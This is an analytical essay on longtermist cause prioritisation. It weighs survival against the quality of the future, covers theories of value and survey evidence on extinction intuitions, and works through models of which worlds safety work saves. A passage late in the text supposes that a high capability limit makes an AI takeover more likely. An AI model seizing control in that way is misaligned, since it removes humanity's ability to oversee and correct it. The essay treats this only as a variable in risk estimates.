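Moorhouse and MacAskill reject equal stakes because of a case from the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under equal stakes, people should then have given the linear theory less than a billionth of its earlier weight in decisions about effects of a known size. It seems absurd for a theory on which size matters to lose influence because the universe turned out to be big. The methods of comparison they find most plausible give the linear theory higher stakes, which lowers F.

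But giving more weight to theories with higher stakes is hard to do in moderation. MacAskill and Assadi make this point when the method favours Dichotomy. Someone who gives extra weight to the theory that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than typical ones should also consider the theories that they are 100,000 times better and 10 billion times better. Unless each theory is much less likely than the one before, the most extreme always dominates, and the expected value of the best uses has no finite limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme theories. The objection applies equally to a low F that depends on giving linear theories higher stakes, so MacAskill, who co-wrote both papers, cannot rely on the method in one and dismiss it in the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill do say they don't want to draw strong conclusions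 from such comparisons.

### Theories that value variety

A newer theory combines a limit on value with a very demanding idea of the best future. *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by MacAskill based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, starts from a problem with standard theories of population ethics. Under these theories, the best use of fixed resources is to find the life that produces the most wellbeing per unit and copy it as many times as possible. MacAskill finds a universe of identical lives impoverished, even if each life is excellent.

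The draft pictures all possible kinds of experience as a landscape in which similar kinds are close together. Each happy experience lights up its own location and the area nearby, but every near-duplicate adds less light than the last. Suffering adds darkness in the same way, and the value of a world is its total light minus its total darkness. In a toy version with nine regions, the value of a world filled with copies of one life can never exceed 6, while that of a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, the landscape is so large that a single kind of life would light up only a tiny part of it.

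Value therefore has a limit, but ordinary good futures do not come close to it. In replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill concludes that the best futures are a very narrow target on this theory. A future of joyful and diverse lives that all derive from human ones could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would lack the very different minds that AI systems or aliens might have. So even someone who rejects linear value because of its extreme gambles can believe that F is low.

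The theory avoids the most extreme gambles, since no prize can exceed the limit. Whether it also avoids the gamble on a utopia 20 times the size depends on how full the landscape already is. Suppose, as in the toy version, that an amount x of happiness in a region is worth x/(x + 1). If a utopia puts 1 unit into each of the nine regions, it is worth 4.5, and one 20 times larger is worth about 8.6. A 10% chance of the larger one is worth only 0.86, so the sure thing is better. If the utopia puts just 0.01 units into each region, it is worth about 0.09, and a 10% chance of the larger one is worth 0.15, so the gamble is better. The draft favours a version in which near-duplicates lose value only once there are huge numbers of them. In that version, a solar-system utopia may well resemble the second case, where the better choice is the gamble that MacAskill found problematic.

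Critics have mainly attacked the idea that variety is good in itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from it. The essay *The Reified Referent* illustrates this with two people who will never learn of each other. In one world, one person enjoys a massage and the other a meal. In a second world, both enjoy the meal, and each person's experience is exactly as good as in the first. Neither person is better off in the first world, yet the saturation view ranks it higher.

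MacAskill answers that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that ruling out all such claims would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that most people would prefer a long life of varied joys to endlessly repeating their best moment, even if they could never get bored. This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because one person lives through all the moments of a varied life, whereas nobody experiences the variety in the sealed rooms.

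A commenter on Forethought's newsletter questions whether the problem of identical lives arises at all. If every person is a copy of the same individual, the friends and relatives they believe they have do not exist. On any theory that values real relationships or the satisfaction of real desires, such people are much worse off than people in a varied world, so ordinary concern for wellbeing is already a reason to prefer variety. But this would not rule out endless copies of a whole community with real relationships. One reader of MacAskill's replies, who raised a similar point, thought repeating an improved Earth many times was much less troubling than repeating one person.

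The same reader objected that if the universe is infinite and sufficiently varied, every kind of experience already exists infinitely many times, so the landscape is already full and nothing humanity does adds any value. Forethought accepts in its draft that this may be true. It suggests using infinitesimal numbers, which are smaller than any ordinary positive number, so that an extra happy life still counts as a tiny improvement. That preserves the ranking of some actions, but on the ordinary scale every future humanity could create would add zero value, and F would be undefined.

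Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects attempts to work out the best future from a theory. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, and that nobody can know the results in advance. If so, the objection applies to every estimate of F, whichever theory of value it uses, because nobody today could describe the best feasible future well enough to measure anything against it. The essay accepts that some futures are much better than others, so people can still compare two policies with foreseeable effects without knowing how good the best future would be.

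## Why intuitions about the comparison are unreliable

Nobody can measure precisely how a surviving future compares with the best one, so people often compare survival with quality by how good or bad the outcomes feel. People who judge this way tend to undervalue the long-term future as a whole, and they usually find losses of quality even harder to notice than the losses from extinction.

### Parfit's comparison

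In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger gap between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and extinction. He disagreed, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild civilisation, while extinction would end humanity's future.

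Whether he was right depends partly on how well humanity would recover. Let G be the long-term value of the future after peace, and r the average share of it that would remain after the 99% war. The gap between peace and the 99% war is (1 − r) × G, and the gap between the 99% war and extinction is r × G. Parfit's answer is correct if r is more than one half, however large or small G is.

If the deaths themselves count, the comparison depends on the size of G. Let D be how bad it would be for everyone now alive to die, apart from any effect on the long-term future. If humanity would recover fully from the 99% war, the gap between peace and that war is 0.99D, and the gap between that war and extinction is G + 0.01D. Parfit's answer then requires G to be greater than 0.98D. So someone might reject his answer because they doubt that humanity would recover, expect little from the future, or care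 most about the people who would die.

### How people answer

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. The lower toll also makes it easier to agree with Parfit, because with full recovery G only has to exceed 0.6D.

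In the main experiment, 1,251 British adults ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then judged which gap was greater, and Schubert and colleagues counted them as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the gap between 80% and 100% dying. Each participant saw one of five versions of the question. The team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

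| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

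Parfit correctly predicted how most people would judge the comparison. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. Reminding people of those consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this conclusion. The evidence from sterilisation is weaker because its effect in the American sample was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

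The largest effect came from describing a very good future, in which humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. But participants given this description were also told that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, whereas those given the reminder were told only that recovery was possible. If a participant thinks r is one half, long-term value adds equally to both gaps, so the answer depends only on the deaths, however good the future is. Some of the rise from 50% to 77% may therefore be due to the assurance that humanity would recover.

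The percentages also exclude everyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who received no further information. When everyone is included, 24% of those students found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 65% of those given the version with a very good future, so the effect is still large. The figure of 86% for people focused on existential risk comes from only 28 respondents, recruited because they already prioritised the problem. It shows that the question detects a real difference in outlook, but not that this group is right.

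Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Reflection might lead people towards Parfit's view, but the experiments did not make anyone reflect more, so the correlation could have another cause.

### Immediate deaths and gradual losses

Intuitions about extinction combine concerns that S × F separates. Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. Only the first two concern the long-term future. A permanent decline in the future's quality could destroy just as much long-term value without harming or frightening anyone alive today.

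Focusing on immediate harm makes extinction seem less different from smaller disasters, but more important relative to a loss of quality. At S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001 to expected value, while raising quality by one percentage point adds 0.008. If the deaths of everyone now alive would be as bad as losing 1% of the best feasible value, the point of survival is worth 0.0011, and the point of quality is still worth about seven times as much. But someone who counted long-term effects at a hundredth of their true size would value the point of survival at 0.00011 and the point of quality at 0.00008, and would choose survival.

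Caring about people alive today is not a mistake. The mistake is to treat that concern as a judgement about the long-term future.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Participants did care about the long-term future when they considered it directly. The reasons they most strongly endorsed for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

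MacAskill argues that failures of quality are much subtler than near-term catastrophes, and that few people feel an urgent need to prevent a moral mistake thousands of years from now. This is plausible, but the main experiments in both papers compare extinction with smaller disasters or present-day problems, never with a permanent loss of quality, so they don't measure how strongly people's intuitions favour survival over quality.

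### Insensitivity to large numbers

People often value preventing a harm about equally whether it would affect thousands of people or billions. Coleman and colleagues tested this by asking 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before governments should make reducing that risk their top priority. The median answer was 20%. Participants who had first considered a risk to everyone in a city of one million people gave a median of 9.5%.

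The stakes of extinction were the same for both groups, so one extra question about a smaller disaster should not have halved the answer. Even 9.5% is hard to justify by the number of deaths. A certain loss of a million people means as many expected deaths as a 0.0125% chance of losing all 8 billion. Counting only deaths, anyone who would make saving the city the top priority if its destruction were certain should set the threshold for extinction no higher than 0.0125%. But these thresholds don't measure value alone, because priorities also depend on how much governments can do about each problem.

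Thinking about the city did not make people give extinction more priority over current issues such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in calculating expected value did not make people give extinction more priority either. In that experiment, with 568 Americans, the average was −0.68 without the lesson and −0.69 with it.

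People's priorities may well depend on how a survey presents the issue, even if arithmetic does not change them. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but the groups that received no intervention averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other, on very similar questions. The two experiments used different samples and asked the questions in a different order.

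The lesson did lower people's median estimate of the probability of extinction this century, from 12% to 5%. If these were estimates of q, and F were 0.1, the potential gain from quality would rise from 66 to 171 times the potential gain from survival. An untrained guess about S is therefore a poor basis for the comparison.

Insensitivity to scale also distorts estimates of F. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a civilisation might never notice it is too small if adding more people does not make existing people better off. Suppose that how good a future feels is proportional to the number of digits in its number of inhabited star systems. A civilisation with 10¹¹ systems would seem about half as good as one with 10²², because 12 digits is about half of 23. If value is actually proportional to the number of systems, the smaller civilisation would be only one 100-billionth as good. Anyone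 with this bias would therefore greatly overestimate F and see little point in work on quality. They would also undervalue survival in absolute terms, because they would not appreciate how much a large future contains.

### Level and fraction

A future can be wonderful by present standards and still be a small fraction as good as the best possible one. MacAskill gives the example of Cockaigne, a land of plenty in medieval myth where everyone stays young and can have as much food and sex as they like. Medieval peasants would probably see today's rich countries as Cockaigne, but these countries are far from perfect. People today could make the same mistake about their own utopias. Suppose the best feasible future were 100 million times as valuable as one that resembled the present. A future a million times as valuable as the one resembling the present would then be worth only 1% of the best,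 and someone who judged it by its improvement on the present would overestimate F.

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw an analogy with people who think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had just one more thing, then get it and notice what else is missing. People who got used to a future that now seems almost ideal would probably find a lot to improve there too. The analogy gives only a weak reason to lower F, because people who get used to good things may also start to underrate them, in which case their original judgement was more accurate.

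Some losses would leave no one dissatisfied, because future people could alter their own preferences, or those of their descendants, until they were content with mediocre lives. People who have engineered their own contentment are poor judges of whether they missed something better. This is a problem for the view of one commenter on MacAskill's post, who held that a future's inhabitants are the best judges of its value because they will be much smarter and understand themselves better. On that view, a stable civilisation that approves of itself is probably close to the best.

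People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a small fraction of the best future's value as worthless. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one would be barren. It might contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than the world has ever had, even though its value is so close to zero on MacAskill and Trammell's scale that an event that locked it in would count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who took "near-zero value" to mean an empty world would therefore undervalue such futures and see too little reason to save a civilisation that was likely to have one.

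MacAskill adds that moving from a 50%-value future to a 60%-value one is as important as moving from 0% to 10%. Value is defined here using gambles, so each step is worth as much as an extra 10% chance of getting the best feasible future instead of extinction. When S is 0.8, each step adds 0.08 to the product. The step from 0% to 10% feels more important because it replaces nothing with something wonderful, while the world at 50% is already wonderful.

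Someone might still be convinced, after careful thought, that getting the first wonderful world matters more. They would then prefer that world for certain to a 10% chance of the best one, so it is worth more than 10% on their scale. If their intuition is sound, it is a reason to raise their estimate of F, not to count some percentage points as more valuable than others.

### Risk aversion and cosmic value

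In a comment on his post, MacAskill worries that many risk-averse intuitions don't carry over to questions about the whole long-term future. For example, people naturally object to autocracy because it could go terribly wrong if the wrong person were in charge. But if value is proportional to resources, he argues, a real chance of a near-best future beyond the solar system is better than the guarantee of an acceptable one. A 15% chance of a future worth 0.9, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.135, more than a guaranteed 0.1.

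Caution about resources makes sense in everyday life because extra resources usually do less and less good. If a person's satisfaction is the square root of their wealth, $2,500 gives them 50 units. A 50% chance of $8,100, with nothing otherwise, gives them an average of only 45 units, even though the average payout is higher, at $4,050. A person who wants only to maximise their expected satisfaction should therefore refuse the gamble. MacAskill thinks these diminishing returns are one reason why liberal institutions that divide resources widely have worked well. If each additional galaxy is as valuable as the last, this reason for caution and for dividing resources widely no longer applies.

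MacAskill's other argument is that the value of the future may be the product of how well it does on several dimensions. For example, a civilisation might have to settle five moral questions, with an even chance of getting each one right. A single ruler would tend to link the answers, making them more likely to be right or wrong together. If value is the share of questions answered correctly, linking the answers leaves the average at one half and only adds risk. But if the future has value only when all five answers are right, the chance of success is about 3% when the answers are independent and 50% when they are fully linked.

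These examples show that the risk of a bad result is not by itself a decisive objection to autocracy, but they do not show that autocracy is worth the risk. If the outcome with an 85% chance in the earlier gamble were worth −0.05 instead of zero, the gamble's expected value would fall to 0.0925, less than the value of the guaranteed future. The argument also assumes that a ruler is as likely as a free society to find the right answers, which is doubtful. MacAskill says he is torn but still has a strong presumption in favour of liberalism and decentralisation.

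Some philosophers think that risk aversion can be rational even without diminishing returns. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Richard Pettigrew considers a choice between two units of utility for certain and a 50% chance of five. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 2.5 units, but Pettigrew, like Lara Buchak, thinks either choice is rational. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he describes a risk-averse person as giving more weight to the worst outcomes, and less to the best, than expected utility theory demands.

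This kind of risk aversion does not always favour survival over quality. Take the simple example from the derivation, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 60% chance of a mediocre future worth 0.02, and a 20% chance of a good future worth 0.34. One way to model risk aversion is to start from the worst outcome and multiply each further improvement by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. The value is then

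0.8² × 0.02 + 0.2² × 0.32 = 0.0256

instead of the expected value of 0.08. Under this rule, the 8 to 1 advantage of a percentage point of quality over one of survival falls to about 5 to 1 if the point comes from making the good future more likely, but rises to about 12 to 1 if it comes from improving the mediocre future. Risk aversion therefore counts against work on quality that aims at a small chance of an excellent future, and in favour of work that makes the most likely surviving future better.

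### Errors or evidence

Intuitions against gambling with a good future might be evidence about value rather than errors. Every theory of value relies partly on judgements about particular cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject some theories because it seems strange for one small utopia to transform the value of millions of galaxies, so they can't dismiss the reluctance to gamble with common-sense utopia just because it is an intuition about something very large.

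People can refuse a gamble for different reasons, which affect S × F differently. If they refuse because a larger utopia adds less value than its size suggests, ordinary good futures are closer in value to the best ones, and F should be higher. If they refuse because of the kind of attitude to risk that Pettigrew defends, F may stay the same, but they are not trying to maximise expected value, so S × F does not rank their options. If they refuse because they fail to grasp the numbers or fear for people alive today, their refusal should affect neither F nor the use of S × F.

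Shrinking the gamble is one way to distinguish these causes. Someone might be offered a choice between a settlement of 1,000 happy people for certain and a 10% chance of 20,000 such people, with nobody otherwise. If they refuse the gamble, a limit on value that only matters at the scale of a solar system can't explain the refusal. If they accept but refuse the same odds for a utopia that fills the solar system, they may believe that value levels off at large sizes. They may also be insensitive to large numbers, but that is less likely when the larger utopia is only 20 times the size of the smaller one than when the choice involves 10²² star systems. Refusing the smaller gamble is therefore better evidence about value.

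Repeating the gamble removes most of the risk. Imagine that 1,000 separate civilisations can each keep a utopia or take a 10% chance of one 20 times the size. If they all decline, there will be 1,000 utopias. If they all gamble, about 100 will succeed, and their utopias will together be as large as about 2,000 of the original ones. Someone who refuses the gamble for one civilisation but recommends it for all 1,000 was probably avoiding risk. Someone who also refuses it for all 1,000 probably thinks that a utopia 20 times the size is less than 10 times as good, or cares about how many civilisations survive. Setting the choice in a distant galaxy, long after everyone now alive has died, would also remove any concern for present people.

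Another test of a judgement is whether people still hold it after considering what they had overlooked. The effect of the reminder in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggests that neglect explains some of the original answers. But half of the British participants who received the reminder still did not find extinction uniquely bad. They may have doubted that humanity would recover from a lesser catastrophe, or decided on reflection to give priority to existing people. Holding to a judgement does not prove that it is sound, however, since people can keep a bias even after it has been explained to them.

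Even indifference to scale can be a considered value. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes a coherent position on which a future is great if one's own part of the universe goes well and the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. People who hold this view can expect a great future even if others control nearly all the galaxies, perhaps by trading with them to prevent whatever they find repugnant. Moorhouse thinks such views may be harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless. If someone holds this view after reflection, their high F does not come from failing to understand how large the universe is.

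## When the worlds saved differ from the average surviving world

When an action makes survival more likely, the marginal rule is to multiply the increase in probability by F, the average value of surviving futures. But the action makes a difference only in worlds where a catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and those worlds could be much worse than the ones that survive anyway. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, raised this as a problem for Bostrom's claim that maximising expected utility simplifies to minimising existential risk. He argued that the value of averting a catastrophe is the value of the particular worlds it would have ended. He reported that neither MacAskill nor Toby Ord had thought of this before and that both considered it a good point.

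### Asteroids and nuclear war

Trammell's main example concerns uncertainty about human psychology. Violence might keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace, or some anger and impulsiveness might always remain and keep causing world wars and mass torture, however good conditions become. An asteroid is equally likely to hit the Earth either way, so deflecting it saves an average world. A nuclear war is more likely if people are incurably violent, so preventing one disproportionately saves violent worlds. Someone who expects peaceful worlds to have better futures should therefore value the same increase in the probability of survival more if it comes from asteroid defence than from preventing war. If violent worlds were worse than extinction, preventing the war could even do harm.

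Bunkers full of canned food would save humanity only after bombs had killed most people, so nobody would expect an average future to follow. Trammell points out that a saved world can have worse prospects than average even if the war never starts. If somebody's work prevented the war, the world was probably more prone to nuclear war than people had thought.

One commenter on the essay noted that much of the risk of nuclear war comes from accidents, which are poor evidence that humanity is violent. Trammell agreed that this narrows the contrast, perhaps until there is little difference between deflecting asteroids and supporting a group like the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Another commenter argued that even a deliberate war would be weak evidence about the distant future, because culture, social science and changes to human biology could make people much less violent over the centuries. Trammell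 accepted this as a reason not to rely on the nuclear example, but replied that the general point could hold for other reasons, such as facts about technology.

A more basic objection is that long-run value may depend on very general facts, such as agents' tendency to seek what makes them happy. If so, a world that narrowly escapes a war will end up about as good as any other surviving world, and the value of saving it is F. Trammell thought a full analysis might well support this conclusion, but that nobody had yet done one.

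Some work saves unusually good worlds. For example, advocates might try to persuade people to care about a wider range of beings. Trammell observed that such advocacy would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if it made people kinder, so the worlds it saved would tend to have good prospects.

In this example, choosing to work on safety may also be evidence that the world contains many people who would make the same choice, and therefore that its future will be good. Trammell raised the question of whether such evidence should count when evaluating the choice, without taking a side. It does count under evidential decision theory, whereas causal decision theory considers only the choice's effects.

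### A model with two states

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical example of the argument in which the world is in one of two equally likely states. In the well-run state, the risk of existential catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future is worth 19% of the best feasible one. In the badly-run state, the risk is 38% and a surviving future is worth 1%. The average risk is 20%, and the average of 19% and 1% is 10%, so the model seems to match the usual figures of S = 0.8 and F = 0.1.

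| | Well-run | Badly-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state and survival | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the state and catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Value of the future given survival | 0.19 | 0.01 | |

Now suppose that somebody's action averts a catastrophe. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the world is badly run, given that a catastrophe would otherwise have happened:

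P(badly-run | catastrophe) = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 0.95

The expected value of the saved future is therefore

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

or 1.9% of the best feasible value. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that, on these numbers, raising S by a percentage point is about five times less valuable than it would seem to someone who assumed that the saved future was worth 10%. They chose the numbers for illustration. Their reason for expecting a discount of some size is that a world where existential risk was high is probably "a shambles in other ways, too". They see no comparably strong reason to expect a low chance of survival in the worlds where people succeed in improving quality.

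### Why F is 12% in this model

The 10% is an average over the two states, but F is an average over surviving futures, and more of the surviving futures are well run. The expected value of the future is

0.49 × 0.19 + 0.31 × 0.01 = 0.0962

and dividing by the 0.8 probability of survival gives F = 0.12, or 12%. Multiplying 0.8 by 10% gives only 0.08, which understates the total by about a sixth. The missing 0.0162 is the covariance of survival and quality across the two states, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Anyone who estimates the two factors separately can make this mistake, if they estimate F by asking how good the future would be in a typical present-day world instead of in the worlds that survive.

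With F at 12%, the product gives the future's expected value exactly. But F overstates the value of each extra point of survival, because the saved future is worth only 1.9%, less than a sixth of F.

MacAskill and Assadi's formula for overall impact still gives the correct result, because it allows an action to change both factors. Suppose an action removes 5% of the risk in each state. S rises from 0.80 to 0.81, but F falls from 12.0% to 11.9%. The action makes no world worse, but most of the newly surviving worlds are badly run, which lowers the average. The existential impact is about 0.0012 and the trajectory impact is about −0.0010, so the overall gain is only 0.0002.

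Dependence also changes how much is at stake in each problem. Eliminating all risk would raise the expected value to 0.10, a gain of 0.0038. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.7038, which is 185 times as large. Someone who knew S and F but assumed that saved worlds were as good as other surviving worlds would calculate a ratio of only 29.

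### How an action divides its effect between the states

The fivefold discount assumes that the action cuts risk by the same proportion in both states. More generally, let p be the probability of a state, d the number of percentage points by which the action reduces risk in that state, and v the value of a surviving future in that state. The average value of the futures saved is the sum of p × d × v over the states, divided by the sum of p × d. Each action in this table raises S by one percentage point overall.

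| What the action does | Points of risk removed, well-run | Points of risk removed, badly-run | Average value of the futures saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only in the badly-run state | 0 | 2 | 1% |
| Removes 5% of the risk in each state | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Removes the same number of points in each state | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Removes a separate danger that is equally likely in both states | 1.2 | 0.8 | 12% |
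| Works only in the well-run state | 2 | 0 | 19% |

If the action reduces risk by the same number of percentage points in each state, the saved future is worth 10%, and the fivefold discount disappears. Asteroid deflection is closer to the next row. Suppose that the 2% and 38% exclude asteroids, and that an asteroid has a 1.25% chance of ending either kind of world. Deflecting it matters only if nothing else destroys civilisation, which is true of 98% of well-run worlds but only 62% of badly-run ones. The worlds saved are then exactly as good on average as the other surviving worlds, so F is the correct value for each percentage point of survival probability.

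A programme against nuclear war might prevent some catastrophes that are accidents unrelated to the state of the world and others that follow the 95 to 5 split. If it prevented equal numbers of each, the saved futures would be worth about 7% on average, which is well below 12% but more than half of it.

So two projects that raise S by the same amount can differ greatly in value, even if neither is designed to affect quality. In this model, a safety measure that works only with competent governments and honest laboratories is worth far more per percentage point of survival than one that works best when institutions have failed. But the second kind of measure may raise survival by many more points. Removing all the risk in the well-run state would add 0.0019 to the expected value of the future, and so would removing all of it in the badly-run state, because the badly-run state has 19 times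 as much risk and each world saved there is worth a nineteenth as much.

In reply to MacAskill, a commenter, JackM, suggested that worlds that achieved a lasting reduction in risk might be unusually good, because achieving one would probably take a lot of coordination. JackM also gave a counterexample, a mass surveillance regime that keeps everyone safe but makes life miserable.

Averting one catastrophe may also be a sign that others are coming. Forethought's *Supplement* notes in a footnote that worlds where people prevent a catastrophe probably have a high risk per year. Suppose, for example, that the risk in each half of the century is 1% in the well-run state and 21% in the badly-run state, which gives nearly the same totals as before. A world that would have survived the first half anyway has about a 90% chance of surviving the second, compared with about 80% for a world that someone's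 action saved in the first half.

### Whether danger and progress have the same cause

The two-state model assumes that dangerous worlds are also worse in other respects. The commenter Larks argued that competition could make the opposite true. Competition between scientists, companies and countries has produced much of human progress, but it also encourages AI developers to take risks. A world under a single all-powerful authority might be more likely to survive but have a worse future.

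If the values in the model are swapped, so that the dangerous state has the 19% futures and the safe state has the 1% futures, a saved future is worth 0.95 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 18%. The average surviving future is worth only 8%, so preventing a catastrophe is more than twice as valuable as the marginal rule implies.

MacAskill accepted that competition has often done better than coordination, but thought it very unclear whether this would continue. He doubted that today's decentralised world is as good as it looks, given how people treat animals and handle existential risk. He also argued that liberal democracies have done better than other societies partly because they are good at science and economic growth, an advantage they won't have after advanced AI. Liberal institutions also help to resolve conflict between people with different aims, but future societies may be able to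 design beings whose aims do not conflict.

These are reasons to doubt that competition will keep improving the future, but they are not evidence that worlds without it will be better. David Mathers objected instead that market economies also depend on coordination within firms and on stable, law-governed states. Larks replied that the argument concerns competition between large groups, whatever happens inside them.

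Someone who is unsure whether the correlation is positive or negative should use a smaller discount. Suppose they are three quarters confident in the original two-state model and one quarter confident in the version with the values swapped. A saved future is then worth about 6% and an average surviving future about 11%, so the discount is a little less than twofold. If they think the two versions are equally likely, there is no discount.

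### Technical facts and messy worlds

Ben West objected that much of the risk depends on technical facts, such as how hard it is to align AI and whether AI systems will rapidly improve their own software. These facts seem to have little to do with whether a surviving civilisation would use its future well. If technical difficulty explains nearly all the difference between safe and dangerous worlds, a dangerous world need not be badly run.

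MacAskill answered that the relevant worlds are those where somebody's action makes the difference. Alignment can't be impossibly hard in those worlds, or the action would have failed. Other people also can't have already done what was necessary, or the action would have been redundant. A sensible civilisation would usually have done it, so he thinks a world that still needed the action is probably "a pretty messed up world".

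The reply works if other people's neglect of a problem is a sign of general dysfunction. Suppose that alignment is solvable but requires a certain safety project, and that without a particular donor the project would go ahead in 90% of well-run worlds but only 10% of badly run ones. The donor is then needed nine times as often in badly run worlds. If the two kinds of world were initially equally likely, and have the same values as before, the futures saved are worth 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19, or 2.8%. The saved worlds would therefore be bad even if West is right that technical difficulty has nothing to do with the quality of the future.

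But a project may also be missing because nobody happened to have the right idea. If this is equally likely in both kinds of world, the saved futures are worth 10% on average. So MacAskill's reply is much stronger for a well-known precaution that companies refuse to pay for than for an unexpected scientific insight. The discount should vary between projects within AI safety, just as it does between asteroids and nuclear war.

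Lukas Gloor, commenting on Trammell's essay in 2022, used similar reasoning to look for combinations of projects that strengthen each other. Alignment research matters most when alignment is solvable, but hard enough that some developers would build misaligned AI if nobody intervened. In that case, research is worth more alongside efforts to spread good safety habits and to build a leading coalition of careful laboratories. Gloor said he often used Trammell's argument but wasn't sure he had ever drawn a useful conclusion from it. He also wondered whether it was suspicious to imagine only the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive. Considering only those worlds is legitimate when calculating the effect of an action, but it makes the answer depend on worlds that are unusually hard to picture.

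### A case where saved worlds are better

MacAskill and Trammell give a counterexample to their own argument. Nobody knows how much capability an AI developer could in principle get from a given amount of computation. If the limit is very high, AI may become dangerous sooner and more suddenly, which makes a takeover more likely. But a civilisation that survives could also create more value with each unit of computation. So someone who prevents a takeover is more likely to be in a world where the limit is high and the future could be very valuable.

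For example, a high limit and a low limit might be equally likely. If the limit is high, the risk of catastrophe is 30% and a surviving future is worth 0.15. If it is low, the risk is 10% and a surviving future is worth 0.05. Three quarters of catastrophes then happen when the limit is high, so averting a catastrophe saves a future worth 0.125 on average, while the average surviving future is worth only about 0.094.

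All of these values must be measured on the same scale. If an evaluator measured each future against the best one possible under its own limit, both kinds of future might score 10%, and the calculation would omit the advantage of saving the high-limit world.

MacAskill and Trammell still think that saved worlds are probably worse than average, because they are unsure how closely the limit is related to either the risk or the value, though they admit that this is debatable. The same doubt applies to their argument, since nobody has measured how closely bad management is related to the risk or to the quality of the distant future. They have shown that the discount could be large, but the two-state model uses an extreme relationship between survival and quality, with a 19-fold difference in both risk and value. A weaker relationship would give a smaller discount. For example, if the risks were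 15% and 25%, and the values 12% and 8%, a saved future would be worth 9.5%, compared with about 10.1% for an average surviving one.

### Whether the quality of the future is already settled

Uncertainty about which kind of world we live in can also reduce the value of work on quality. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers two reasons for giving humanity a 10% chance of flourishing. Someone might think the outcome depends on what people do, or they might be about 90% sure that a great future is out of reach and think it almost guaranteed otherwise. In the second case, people can change the outcome in few of the possible worlds. With the essay's numbers, allowing for wide uncertainty about the default chance of flourishing makes work on quality look about half as promising.

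Suppose a reform raises the odds of a great future by 1%. If the chance of a great future is 10%, the reform adds about 0.09 percentage points. If the chance is instead either 1%, with probability 0.9, or 91%, with probability 0.1, the average is still 10%, but the reform adds only about 0.017 points on average. This is less than a fifth as much, because a small change in the odds barely changes the chance when the outcome is nearly certain either way.

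Most safety work will also make no difference if alignment is probably either trivial or hopeless. In the two-state model, where the risk is 2% or 38%, an action that slightly improves the odds of survival removes about 20% fewer percentage points of risk than it would if the risk were known to be 20%. So this argument gives someone a reason to prioritise survival only if they think the quality of the future is more settled than survival is.

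### Improving quality when survival is unlikely

Even when catastrophe is very likely, there can be more to gain from improving the future's quality than from making survival more likely, as long as S is larger than F. But work on quality makes a difference only in surviving worlds, and when survival is unlikely, those worlds may be very different from the one people now expect.

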